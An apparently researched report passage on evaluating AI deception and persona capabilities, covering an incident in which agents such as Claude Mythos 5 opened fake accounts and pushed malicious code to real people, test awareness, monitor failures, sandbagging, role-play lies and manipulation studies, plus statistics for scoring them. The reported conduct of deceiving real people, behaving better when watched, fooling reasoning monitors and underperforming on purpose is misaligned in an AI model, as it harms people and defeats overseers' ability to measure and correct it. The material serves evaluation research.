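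Some agents noticed the simulation, which also complicates the results. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, and the other models in fewer than 10 per cent. An agent that has correctly recognised a simulation may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. That seems right for deciding whether a model needs further study, but Astra's 32 per cent is still not a forecast of how it would treat real people.

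### Better behaviour, or a recognised test?

Newer Claude models did far better in both investigations. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of cases, and they were much more willing to stop once it had started. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

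Some of the evidence that better training explains the improvement comes from Anthropic's work after the earlier incidents. Anthropic measured biased reasoning with new tests that it had kept out of training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates among its production models. It also found that more training on good behaviour reduced the problem, so training is a plausible cause of the improvement. In AISI's 100 exercises, the newer Claude models usually gave the right reasons for holding back.

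AISI has doubts because those models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in 2 per cent of its runs, and identified the purpose of the test in 45 per cent of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models recognised it much more often. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in ordinary use. After reading replays by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that this might partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record.

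An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more because it thinks nothing is real, while one that suspects its behaviour is being graded may attack less. Asking only whether the model "knew it was a test" would not distinguish between these suspicions.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. Researchers could compare the attack rate in runs where a model mentioned a test of its conduct with the rate in runs where it didn't, though models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. The size of the improvement also varies with the test. In an earlier exercise that Anthropic built around its own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither team's replays included Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic has since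 released and thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Both investigators had a stake in the answer, since AISI ran the exercise and Anthropic built the model. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. In October, it said it was sharing the transcripts with METR for the review.

### Containing open-ended tests

An evaluator who gives an agent a goal and an internet connection can't know in advance whom it will contact. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is building finer controls over what agents can reach, and according to Infobae it will run exercises of this kind offline until stricter controls are ready. It is also adding checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, since an agent that can't may look for another route.

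Monitoring has to happen while the agent is working. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. AISI then shut down every run within about an hour. Purpose-built monitoring might have caught the first fake account.

However, a monitor that relies on the agent's own explanations could miss it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier Mythos 5 incident, the monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards failed to flag it, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the same kind of behaviour. In a test where agents might invent identities, it is therefore safer to trigger the monitor on an action, such as opening an account or writing to a stranger, whatever reason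 the agent gives.

Evaluators also need to isolate runs. When agents can leave accounts and instructions for each other in public places, one agent's misconduct can spread to others and distort the count of how often misconduct arises independently.

AISI's replays suggest that telling the agent not to deceive anyone would greatly reduce deception but not reliably prevent it. The instruction would also change what the test measures, from whether the model chooses deception when free to do so to whether it obeys a rule. An evaluator interested in propensity should leave the choice open and use network controls to keep the agent from reaching real people. A closed copy of a website with simulated users would do this, but it would be less realistic, and the agent may notice the difference.

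Past tests are also worth reviewing. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by August, according to iTnews. Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set with internet access, in which it later found another incident.

If containment fails, someone has to tell the people affected, regardless of who is legally responsible. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Researchers who deceive volunteers plan before a study begins how they will disclose the deception, and evaluators running open-ended tests could also plan in advance how they would notify people.

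## Scoring success and reading small samples

AISI could count its agents' fake accounts from its logs. Most persona evaluations have to score whether a person believed the persona and what that person did as a result, which are harder to observe. The eight measures below cover most of this work. Each one needs a human baseline, because real people also arouse suspicion, contradict themselves and get turned down.

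| Measure | Formula | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Conversations in which the target judges the persona human ÷ all conversations judged | How often targets accept real people as human |
| Survival to day *t* | For each day up to *t*, take 1 − (newly suspicious targets ÷ targets still writing and unsuspicious), then multiply the results | How long real people go without arousing suspicion |
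| Contradiction rate | 100 × messages that conflict with an earlier one ÷ all the persona's messages | How often people misstate facts about their own lives |
| Recovery rate | Challenges after which the target drops the doubt ÷ all challenges | How often wrongly accused people talk their way out |
| Trust score | Average of the target's answers to a questionnaire | The same questionnaire about a human partner |
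| Share of messages | Target's messages to the persona ÷ target's messages to both partners | A human partner who is equally available |
| Compliance rate | Targets who do what the persona asks ÷ all targets who started | The same request from a human partner |
| Cost per complying target | All costs, including failed attempts ÷ targets who comply | Wages and training for people doing the same job |

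### Whether the persona holds up

The pass rate is easy to misread because it partly reflects how readily judges call anyone human. A judge who always answers "human" gives every model 100 per cent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a pass rate of 54 per cent for GPT-4. The judges called real people human only 67 per cent of the time, so 67 per cent is a better baseline than 100. Despite the paper's title, GPT-4 scored 13 points lower than real people.

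A pass rate also records only whether each attempt succeeded. For a persona that has to last for weeks, evaluators can record when each target first becomes suspicious and apply survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this method on agents that could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) points out that survival analysis separates whether a conversation fails from when it fails. The method can also include conversations that end before anything goes wrong.

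Suppose 20 targets start a week-long test. On day two, two of them become suspicious, so the persona survives with 90 per cent of targets. Eight more leave after day three without voicing doubt, which leaves ten. On day five, three of the ten become suspicious, so the persona survives with 70 per cent of them. The estimated survival to day seven is 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 per cent. Counting the eight leavers as convinced would have given 75 per cent, and excluding them would have given 58 per cent.

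The calculation assumes that people who leave are no more suspicious than people who stay. That is doubtful in a persona evaluation, because someone who suspects a scam may stop replying. Evaluators also have to measure suspicion without causing it, and asking about it every day would make people suspicious. They could instead ask each target once, on a randomly chosen day, and then end that target's participation, but this requires more people. Suspicion can also pass. Some volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment doubted their partner and then changed their minds, and a measure of first suspicion would count them as failures.

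To count contradictions, evaluators need a way to provoke them. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated interrogation for personas that stand in for human research participants. Each persona answered 50 questions, many based on its earlier answers, and then answered the opening questions again. The software looked for contradictions, checked claims about the outside world with web searches, and compared the repeated answers. None of the eight groups of personas was as consistent overall as 63 real people. These personas weren't trying to deceive anyone, but the same scoring would work for ones that were.

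A persona can avoid contradictions by saying very little. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the share of questions it properly answers with the share of its responses that are free of contradiction. They use the harmonic mean (twice the product of the two shares, divided by their sum), which stays low if either share is low. A persona that answers 45 of 50 questions and contradicts itself five times scores about 0.90. One that dodges 40 of the 50 and never contradicts itself scores 0.33. For a deceptive persona, reporting the two shares separately is better, since a real person might also dodge a stranger's questions and be believed.

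Automatic graders can overcount contradictions in long conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a metric in which a model compares each message with every earlier one. For 100 messages, that is 4,950 comparisons, so a grader that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would report about five false contradictions. A person should check the flagged pairs. Evaluators should also compare personas over conversations of equal length, because a persona that makes more claims has more chances to contradict itself.

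Many contradictions do no damage because the target never notices them. The recovery rate covers only those that lead to a challenge, meaning a message in which the target questions the persona's identity or points out a mistake. Gressel and colleagues say that nearly all the volunteers who expressed doubts decided that the model was human, but they give no counts, so readers can't tell how many challenges the model survived. A target may drop the subject out of politeness, so evaluators should decide beforehand what counts as recovery, for example no further doubts for two days and a later rating of the persona as probably human.

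### What the persona gets from the target

In the WhatsApp experiment, volunteers rated each partner on 13 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements came from the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, three on reliableness and three on emotional trust. Three came from the Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale, which concerns online communication, and four from the Connection During Conversations Scale. Gressel and colleagues averaged the scales into an overall score and compared the partners with paired t-tests, which use the difference between each volunteer's ratings of the two partners.

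These are much shorter than the published scales. The connection scale introduced in *Measuring the experience of social connection within specific social interactions* (Okabe-Miyamoto, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) has 14 statements, each with seven possible answers, about one particular conversation. Gressel and colleagues used four reworded statements, each with five possible answers, about a week of conversations. Evidence that the full scale works doesn't automatically apply to the short one.

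Some of the statements are also poorly suited to evaluating a persona. One asks whether the partner would turn up to a planned meeting, which volunteers couldn't find out in a text-only study. Another asks whether the volunteer's opinions on WhatsApp match those in real life, which has nothing to do with the partner. Volunteers answered the same statements about both partners, so these flaws don't explain why the model scored higher, but they make it less clear what the higher score means. Gressel and colleagues made five comparisons, and a strict correction for that would require p-values below 0.01. Emotional trust (0.004) and the overall score (0.007) meet this threshold, but felt connection (0.020) doesn't.

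The share of messages measures attention without relying on anyone's opinion, but the model's share of 70 to 80 per cent may partly reflect how available it was. Counting only the conversations that the target started would better measure interest.

The compliance rate is the most relevant measure for fraud because it measures what a target does. It depends heavily on the request, so evaluators need to compare it with the rate when a stranger makes the same request, as well as with the human partner's rate. If 30 per cent of volunteers would install any app that a study team recommended, a week of conversation that ended in 46 per cent compliance added only 16 percentage points. When a model sometimes refuses the task, evaluators also need to measure separately how often it attempts the task and how often it succeeds.

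Cost per complying target shows whether a scam would be profitable, but few studies report enough to calculate it. Squire's simulations cost about $18 and produced 737 payments, or 2.4 cents per payment. That excludes the accounts, phones and search for victims that a real scam requires. The WhatsApp experiment gives a rough human baseline, assuming its employees spent the full required 15 minutes a day on each volunteer. Over a week, the 22 volunteers would have taken 38.5 hours of employee time. Four of them installed the app, so each complying target took 9.6 hours, excluding training. With so few successes, the figure is unstable. One more would have lowered it to 7.7 hours, and one fewer would have raised it to 12.8.

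### Why trust and compliance can disagree

A trust score measures someone's opinion, which is only one of the reasons they might comply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, notes that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because approaching an expert was socially harder.

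*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm a chatbot was and how much it tailored its answers to the user. In each condition, 38 to 44 per cent of participants switched from approving the experts' position to rejecting it. The researchers found no evidence that warmth or tailoring affected these decisions by changing trust, although participants who trusted the chatbot's competence were somewhat more likely to switch. These results are a reason not to use a warm persona's trust score to predict how many people will obey it.

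Compliance is an imperfect measure of trust, since one volunteer may adore the persona but have no use for the app, while another may install it just to be polite. Compliance is also all or nothing. If a volunteer would agree to the request only at a trust level of 4 on a five-point scale, the compliance rate won't show that a persona raised their trust from 2 to 3. In the WhatsApp experiment, the request came on the last day, before the end-of-week questionnaire, so it could have affected the trust ratings. A volunteer who had just installed the app might have rated the partner higher to justify it, and one who disliked being asked might have rated the partner lower. A short trust questionnaire on day six would have avoided this, but it might have made volunteers think about their partners' motives.

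A task with a graded outcome would reduce some of these problems. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points they could exchange for money and decided how many to entrust to an AI. The AI received three times that amount and could return any amount. An evaluator could have both partners ask for points in the same way, so taste in apps would not affect the result. Each target would then provide a number between 0 and 100 instead of a yes or no, so a smaller sample would usually be enough.

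### Reworking 46 against 18 per cent

Gressel and colleagues give their compliance rates only as percentages. With 22 volunteers, the nearest whole numbers are 10 who complied with the model (45.5 per cent) and 4 who complied with the human partners (18.2 per cent). They call the difference significant but report no test of it. In the abstract, the two rates come directly after "p = 0.007", which refers to the trust scores.

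A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval works well in small samples. For *k* successes among *n* people, its centre is (*k* + 1.92) ÷ (*n* + 3.84), and it extends in each direction by 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) ÷ (*n* + 3.84).

For the model, the interval is centred on 11.92 ÷ 25.84, or 46 per cent, and extends 19 points each way, from 27 to 65 per cent. For the human partners, the interval runs from 7 to 39 per cent. The model's true compliance rate with people like these could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to almost two thirds.

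The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the rates differ, especially as the same people met both partners. The appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the volunteers who complied with one partner and refused the other. If the partners were equally effective, each of these volunteers would be equally likely to have complied with either one.

The published percentages don't show how many volunteers complied with both partners. If all four who complied with the human partner also complied with the model, six complied only with the model and none only with the human. If each of those six had been equally likely to comply only with the human, the probability of all six complying only with the model would be 1 in 64. Doubling this to allow for an equally one-sided result in the other direction gives p = 0.03.

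If three complied with both partners, the split is seven to one in the model's favour. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, one has no tosses in the human partner's favour and eight have exactly one. Doubling those nine to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 18 ÷ 256, or 0.07. If nobody complied with both, the split is ten to four. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of fourteen tosses, 1,471 favour the model at least that strongly, and doubling again gives p = 0.18.

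| Complied with both | Only with the model | Only with the human partner | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The last column uses the mid-p test, a less cautious version of the exact test that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends it because the exact test too often misses real differences. In 9,595 scenarios without a real difference, the mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5 per cent. One of the paper's examples, a study of 21 children, has the same seven-to-one split, with an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p of 0.039. The choice of test can therefore decide whether a result counts as significant,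 so evaluators should choose the test before they see the data.

If complying with one partner were independent of complying with the other, about two volunteers would have complied with both (22 × 0.455 × 0.182 = 1.8). Some people install apps more readily than others, which would raise that number. But both requests came on the same day, so complying with one may have made volunteers less likely to comply with the other, which would lower it. Without the actual count, the experiment is best read as suggesting a difference in compliance, not establishing one.

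The researchers should have published the four counts behind the percentages (both partners, only the model, only the human, neither), the name of the test, its p-value, and an interval for the 27-point difference. With a standard small-sample adjustment, that interval would run from about 4 to 46 points in the case most favourable to the model, and from −6 to 56 in the least favourable. Even a very small p-value would not have shown that the model's conversation caused the difference, because the two partners recommended different apps.

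### How many volunteers would be enough

Evaluators usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For pairs like these, the approximate number of people needed is

*N* = (1.96 × √*s* + 0.84 × √(*s* − *D*²))² ÷ *D*²

where *D* is the difference between the two compliance rates and *s* is the share of people who comply with exactly one partner.

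Here *D* is 0.273, but *s* is unknown. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the equivalent quantity in medical testing. The lower limit is *D* itself, and the upper limit is the value of *s* if the two outcomes were unrelated, which is 0.47 here. With these limits, the formula gives a sample size between 27 and 48 people. If installing one app made volunteers less likely to install the other, *s* could reach 0.64 and the study would need 65 people.

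With only 22 finishers and unrelated outcomes, the original experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a true difference of 27 points. A reasonable minimum would be about 50 finishers, which would mean enrolling about 73 volunteers if they dropped out at the same rate. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that the free program G*Power can do the exact calculation.

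Fifty finishers may still be too few, because striking results from small studies are often partly due to luck. If the true rates were 33 and 18 per cent and the outcomes were unrelated, a study would need about 135 finishers. Giving each volunteer only one partner would prevent the requests from interfering with each other, but that design would need about 45 finishers per group, or 90 in all, to detect the original difference.

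Small samples are also poor evidence that something doesn't happen. None of the 22 volunteers who finished had a distress event, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent.

### Leavers, repeated messages and lucky prompts

Excluding people who dropped out can make even a large study misleading. The WhatsApp experiment's published compliance rates exclude ten of the 32 people who enrolled. With those ten included, the rates would be 31 and 13 per cent if they had all refused both requests, and 63 and 44 per cent if they had all complied with both. In either case the difference is 19 points and McNemar's p-value stays the same, because the test uses only people who responded differently to the two partners.

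The result changes if the people who left would have treated the model and the human partner differently. Among all 32 people, the difference could range from 50 points in the model's favour to 13 points in the human partner's. Neither extreme is credible, but an evaluator can narrow the range by asking people why they are leaving. The safest main figure is the compliance rate among everyone who started, with those who left counted as not having complied.

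Another mistake is to treat many messages from one person as independent evidence. Suppose a grader rates 100 messages from each of 22 volunteers for signs of trust. A trusting person's messages resemble one another, so the 2,200 ratings aren't independent. If the correlation between ratings of the same person's messages is 0.2, the variance of the average rating is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times what it would be for independent ratings. The 2,200 ratings then carry about as much information as 106 independent ones, and error bars that ignored the correlation would be too narrow by a factor of about 4.6.

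The remedy is to calculate uncertainty by person, as Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related test items. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those evaluators typically report. The same problem arises if a few employees are the human partners for many volunteers, since one employee's bad week affects all of that employee's conversations. It also affects simulations such as Squire's, which ran 1,200 conversations but used only one type of scam and four buyer briefs, so more of these conversations would provide little evidence about other scams.

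Reporting only the best of several prompts also exaggerates success. If five prompts each have a true pass rate of 40 per cent and an evaluator tests each one in 50 conversations, the best will score about 48 per cent on average, by luck alone. With 20 conversations each, the best will average about 53 per cent. Jones and Bergen reported a 49.7 per cent pass rate in 2023 for GPT-4's best-performing prompt, so that figure may be slightly too high.

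Evaluators measuring capability can legitimately look for the best prompt, as long as the final score comes from conversations that were not used to choose it. They can do this by choosing the prompt in a pilot and then testing it on new people. Jones and Bergen did so in their 2025 experiment, and they also registered their plan in advance and repeated the test in a second population.

### What a report must state

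A checklist for research papers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks authors to explain what their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It also warns against error bars that include impossible values. The simplest textbook formula does this in small samples: if 1 of 22 targets complied, it would give an interval from −4 to 13 per cent. A report on a persona evaluation should meet these requirements and also state:

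- the model version, what the system prompt and scaffold did, how many versions the team tried, and how it chose the final one;
- how the team recruited targets, what they believed about their partners, and when and how the team asked them;
- how many human partners took part, their training, pay and working hours, and every way in which their task differed from the model's;
- what the persona asked for, and whether the human partner made the same request in the same way;
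- how many people started, how many left, on which day and why, and the result with leavers counted as not complying;
- the counts behind every percentage, including all four combinations if each target met both partners;
- an interval for each rate and for the difference, the name of the test, and whether the team chose it before seeing the data;
- whether the analysis counts people, conversations or messages, and how it deals with several results from one person;
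- the full wording of the questionnaires, with any changes to published scales;
- how often the model refused or broke character, and how often a person stepped in;
- every outcome the team measured, including those that showed no difference;
- the total cost, including staff time and failed attempts.

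## Separating ability from the way the task is framed

A persona evaluation can produce a low compliance rate because the model is bad at deceiving people or because it seldom tries. To tell these apart, evaluators can count attempts as well as successes:

overall success = share of runs in which the model attempts the deception × success among attempts

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model 100 times, in plain words, to pose as a person and get a target to install an app. The model attempts this in 10 runs and succeeds in 4. The evaluator then presents the same task as part of a novel, and the model attempts it in 90 runs and succeeds in 36.

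| Invented example | Runs | Attempts | Successes | Overall success | Success among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 100 | 10 | 4 | 4% | 40% |
| Fiction framing | 100 | 90 | 36 | 36% | 40% |

The fiction framing made the model more willing to attempt deception, which raised the overall rate from 4 to 36 per cent. It did not make the model better at deception, since the model succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts both with and without the framing. The overall rate therefore shouldn't be used to judge ability, but it is the right figure for judging the risk of fraud, because a fraudster who knew about the framing would get nine times as many victims.

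The bare request is also a poor way to measure ability because it produced only ten attempts. The Wilson interval for the true success rate is 17 to 69 per cent with 4 successes in 10 attempts, and 30 to 50 per cent with 36 in 90. To measure the ability of a model that usually refuses, evaluators need a framing it accepts or a helpful-only version with less safety training.

### When the split misleads

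The formula's result depends on how an attempt is defined. Suppose that in 45 of the 90 attempts under the fiction framing, the model introduces its persona but never asks the target to install anything, so those runs cannot succeed. If the other 45 succeed at the usual 40 per cent, there are 18 successes, and success among attempts falls to 20 per cent, wrongly suggesting that the model has lost half its ability. Counting a run as an attempt only if the persona makes the request would restore the 40 per cent.

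Evaluators should therefore decide in advance which observable action counts as an attempt. The definition should include unskilful attempts, because otherwise every model would look skilful.

Evaluators can also record whether a model carries out a behaviour, as a stage between attempting it and succeeding. *Fig* (2026) labels all three stages separately in 2,642 episodes from games between AI agents. The number of episodes with deception dropped considerably from each stage to the next, which the researchers take as a sign that models struggle to keep a deception going over several turns. If evaluators recorded only attempts and successes, they couldn't tell a model that abandons its story from one that tells it to the end and isn't believed.

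Each additional stage adds labels that may be wrong. For cooperation, the *Fig* grader labeled whether the outcome was "mutually beneficial", and it sometimes treated this as winning the game. In one game, agents cooperated 15 times but the grader counted only two successes.

A model may also attempt only the easier cases, which makes it look more able than it is. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, gives a possible example. In one test, each model had to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question, and a second model then read the paragraph and answered the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it supported the claim, it misled the second model 91 per cent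 of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent across the models.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections misled nobody, its overall rate would be about 33 per cent (0.36 × 0.91). A model that never declined and had the median success rate would score 63 per cent and appear almost twice as persuasive. The overall rate understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, but the 91 per cent success rate may overstate it, since the model may have supported the claims easiest to make plausible. Comparing models only on the questions they all attempted would be fairer, though it would leave fewer questions.

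### Refusing, holding back and other causes of a low score

Direct refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to find. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, the codeword test. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which measures the model as its users would encounter it. Excluding refusals measures how it performs when it complies. Both methods are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used. Five of the seven academic studies the researchers took their tests from don't mention refusals.

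Indirect refusals are harder to count because they look like poor work. In the false-claim test, models declined, directly or indirectly, in 12 to 84 per cent of paragraphs, depending on the model, and those that declined more often scored lower. The more capable models also tended to decline more often. A regulator who treated the test's ranking as a measure of ability would have concluded that the stronger models were less dangerous.

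However, refusals don't fully explain why the tests ranked the models differently. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. Excluding direct refusals and empty answers raised it only to 0.34. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero before any exclusions. Five models is a small sample, and the targets in these tests were other models, not people. Still, an evaluator who has separated attempts from successes on one task shouldn't assume that the result holds for another.

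Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is more troublesome because it looks like a failed attempt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention that a model might do badly on a test because it reasons that a low score will make it more likely to be deployed. Counting attempts and successes separately would then wrongly suggest that the model tries often but has little ability.

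They also describe a milder case in which a user asked Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Without the explanation, a grader would simply have marked the answer wrong.

Evaluators can look for underperformance by changing only the consequences the model expects from its score and seeing whether the score changes. Developers can also train a copy of the model on a few successful examples. A large improvement after so little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Neither check is conclusive, since a model might hold back in every version of the test.

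Weak prompting or scaffolding lowers a model's score even when it isn't deliberately underperforming. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. Technical limits can affect scores just as much. In one test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models had to argue for a wrong answer in messages of at most 512 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words). When the researchers removed the limit, the results became more consistent and the ranking of the models changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the old and new rankings.

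A model's belief that nobody real is involved can also distort its score, and that belief may be wrong, as the case of Claude Mythos 5 showed. Telling the model to play a character adds to the problem, because the model may then treat the whole conversation as fiction.

### Does a model that plays a part intend to deceive?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that role-play may involve no intent to deceive. They want to test detectors for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This requires examples that are definitely deceptive, and researchers often get them by putting a model in an invented scenario. But a model that reads its system prompt as a writing exercise may be acting like an actor or novelist, who says false things and expects the audience to know they are false.

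One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie. The model plays a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and has a reason to conceal a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but surrounded the lie with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as in a short story. The benchmark counts this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

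To test this, the researchers showed several Google models system prompts from MASK, along with prompts that real developers had written for their products, and asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All the models except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones, and larger, newer models were generally more sceptical. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write each prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

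These answers show that the models can recognise an artificial scenario when asked about it. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so a model that answers this way may not have been thinking about realism while it played the part.

Another of their experiments suggests that a prompt can do more than start a role-play. Models playing MASK characters almost always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were neither lies nor acting. Evaluators should record the exact wording of the instruction, since one word can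 affect how firmly a model holds on to an identity.

The model's intent makes little difference to the person being deceived. Unlike a theatre audience, which knows it is watching a play, the WhatsApp volunteers and the dating-app customers didn't know that a model was writing to them. Smith and colleagues accept that deception without strategic intent can do harm. They set it aside because developers can find and correct it by observing behaviour, whereas a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat such checks.

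Their argument therefore doesn't invalidate a capability result obtained through role-play, since the result still shows what an operator could get from the model. It does mean that the same result isn't evidence of what the model would do on its own. Role-play can also distort a capability score, because the model may add narration that makes a message unconvincing, such as a description of the persona's steady voice in a text message. Evaluators should read some of the messages to check that the model is writing to a person rather than composing a scene.

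Evaluators interested in intent can change what the target believes and see whether the persona adapts. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence an opponent and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. In an evaluation, the target could tell the persona that they already know they are talking to a model. If the persona carries on unchanged, it is probably following a script. If it changes its approach, the model is at least responding to what the target thinks. But a model playing a clever liar would also respond, so this test distinguishes planning from reflex but doesn't show whether the model is role-playing.

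### Misleading a reader without being told to

A text can also mislead when nobody has asked for deception. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrote short accounts of personal events, some true and some made up, to fool software trained to tell the two apart. Each writer had up to ten tries and saw how the software classified each one. The analysis covers 223 people's attempts at the task and 278 by the model.

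| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false account read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account read as false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The researchers then asked the model to paraphrase the accounts, without mentioning deception. The software classified 35.4 per cent of the paraphrased false accounts as true, compared with 53.8 per cent on the first try when the model was told to deceive. Ordinary rewriting could therefore account for about two thirds of the first-try successes.

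The formula at the start of this section assumes that success never happens without an attempt. When it does, evaluators need a second term:

overall success = (share with an attempt × success among attempts) + (share without an attempt × success without an attempt)

In the invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of targets install the app even when the model does not try to deceive them. Under the bare request, the 90 runs without an attempt would then produce 4.5 installations on average, more than the four that followed a deception. To measure this background rate, an evaluator needs a control in which the model talks to the target honestly.

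The model's failure to make true accounts look false is harder to interpret. Pfründer and colleagues found that people added signs of real experience, such as sensory detail, when they wanted to sound truthful and removed them when they wanted to sound deceptive. The model added them in both cases. The researchers conclude that it lacks a working idea of how lies read, and they believe it was trying because the deceptive instruction improved its results. But the instruction helped only with making false accounts read as true. When the model had to make true accounts read as false, it succeeded on the first try in none of the cases with the instruction and in 0.8 per cent without it. A model that can't do the task and one that isn't trying could both produce this result.

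The researchers also gave the model no worked examples, though these might have helped, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The model beat people at making something invented sound real, which is mainly what a persona has to do. But this result shows only that it fooled one piece of software, which had been right 78 per cent of the time before anyone tried to fool it, and human readers may react to different signs.

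### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Google DeepMind measured attempts at manipulation separately from their effects in a much larger experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then stated their view again. They could then act on that view, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

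The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the control condition, participants read cards that favoured one side. The design would suit a persona evaluation, although this study wasn't one because the model didn't pose as a person.

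A second model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appealing to fear or guilt, creating false urgency and maligning other groups. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of those from the model given only a goal. The effects on participants differed much less. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

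| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplement: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplement: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

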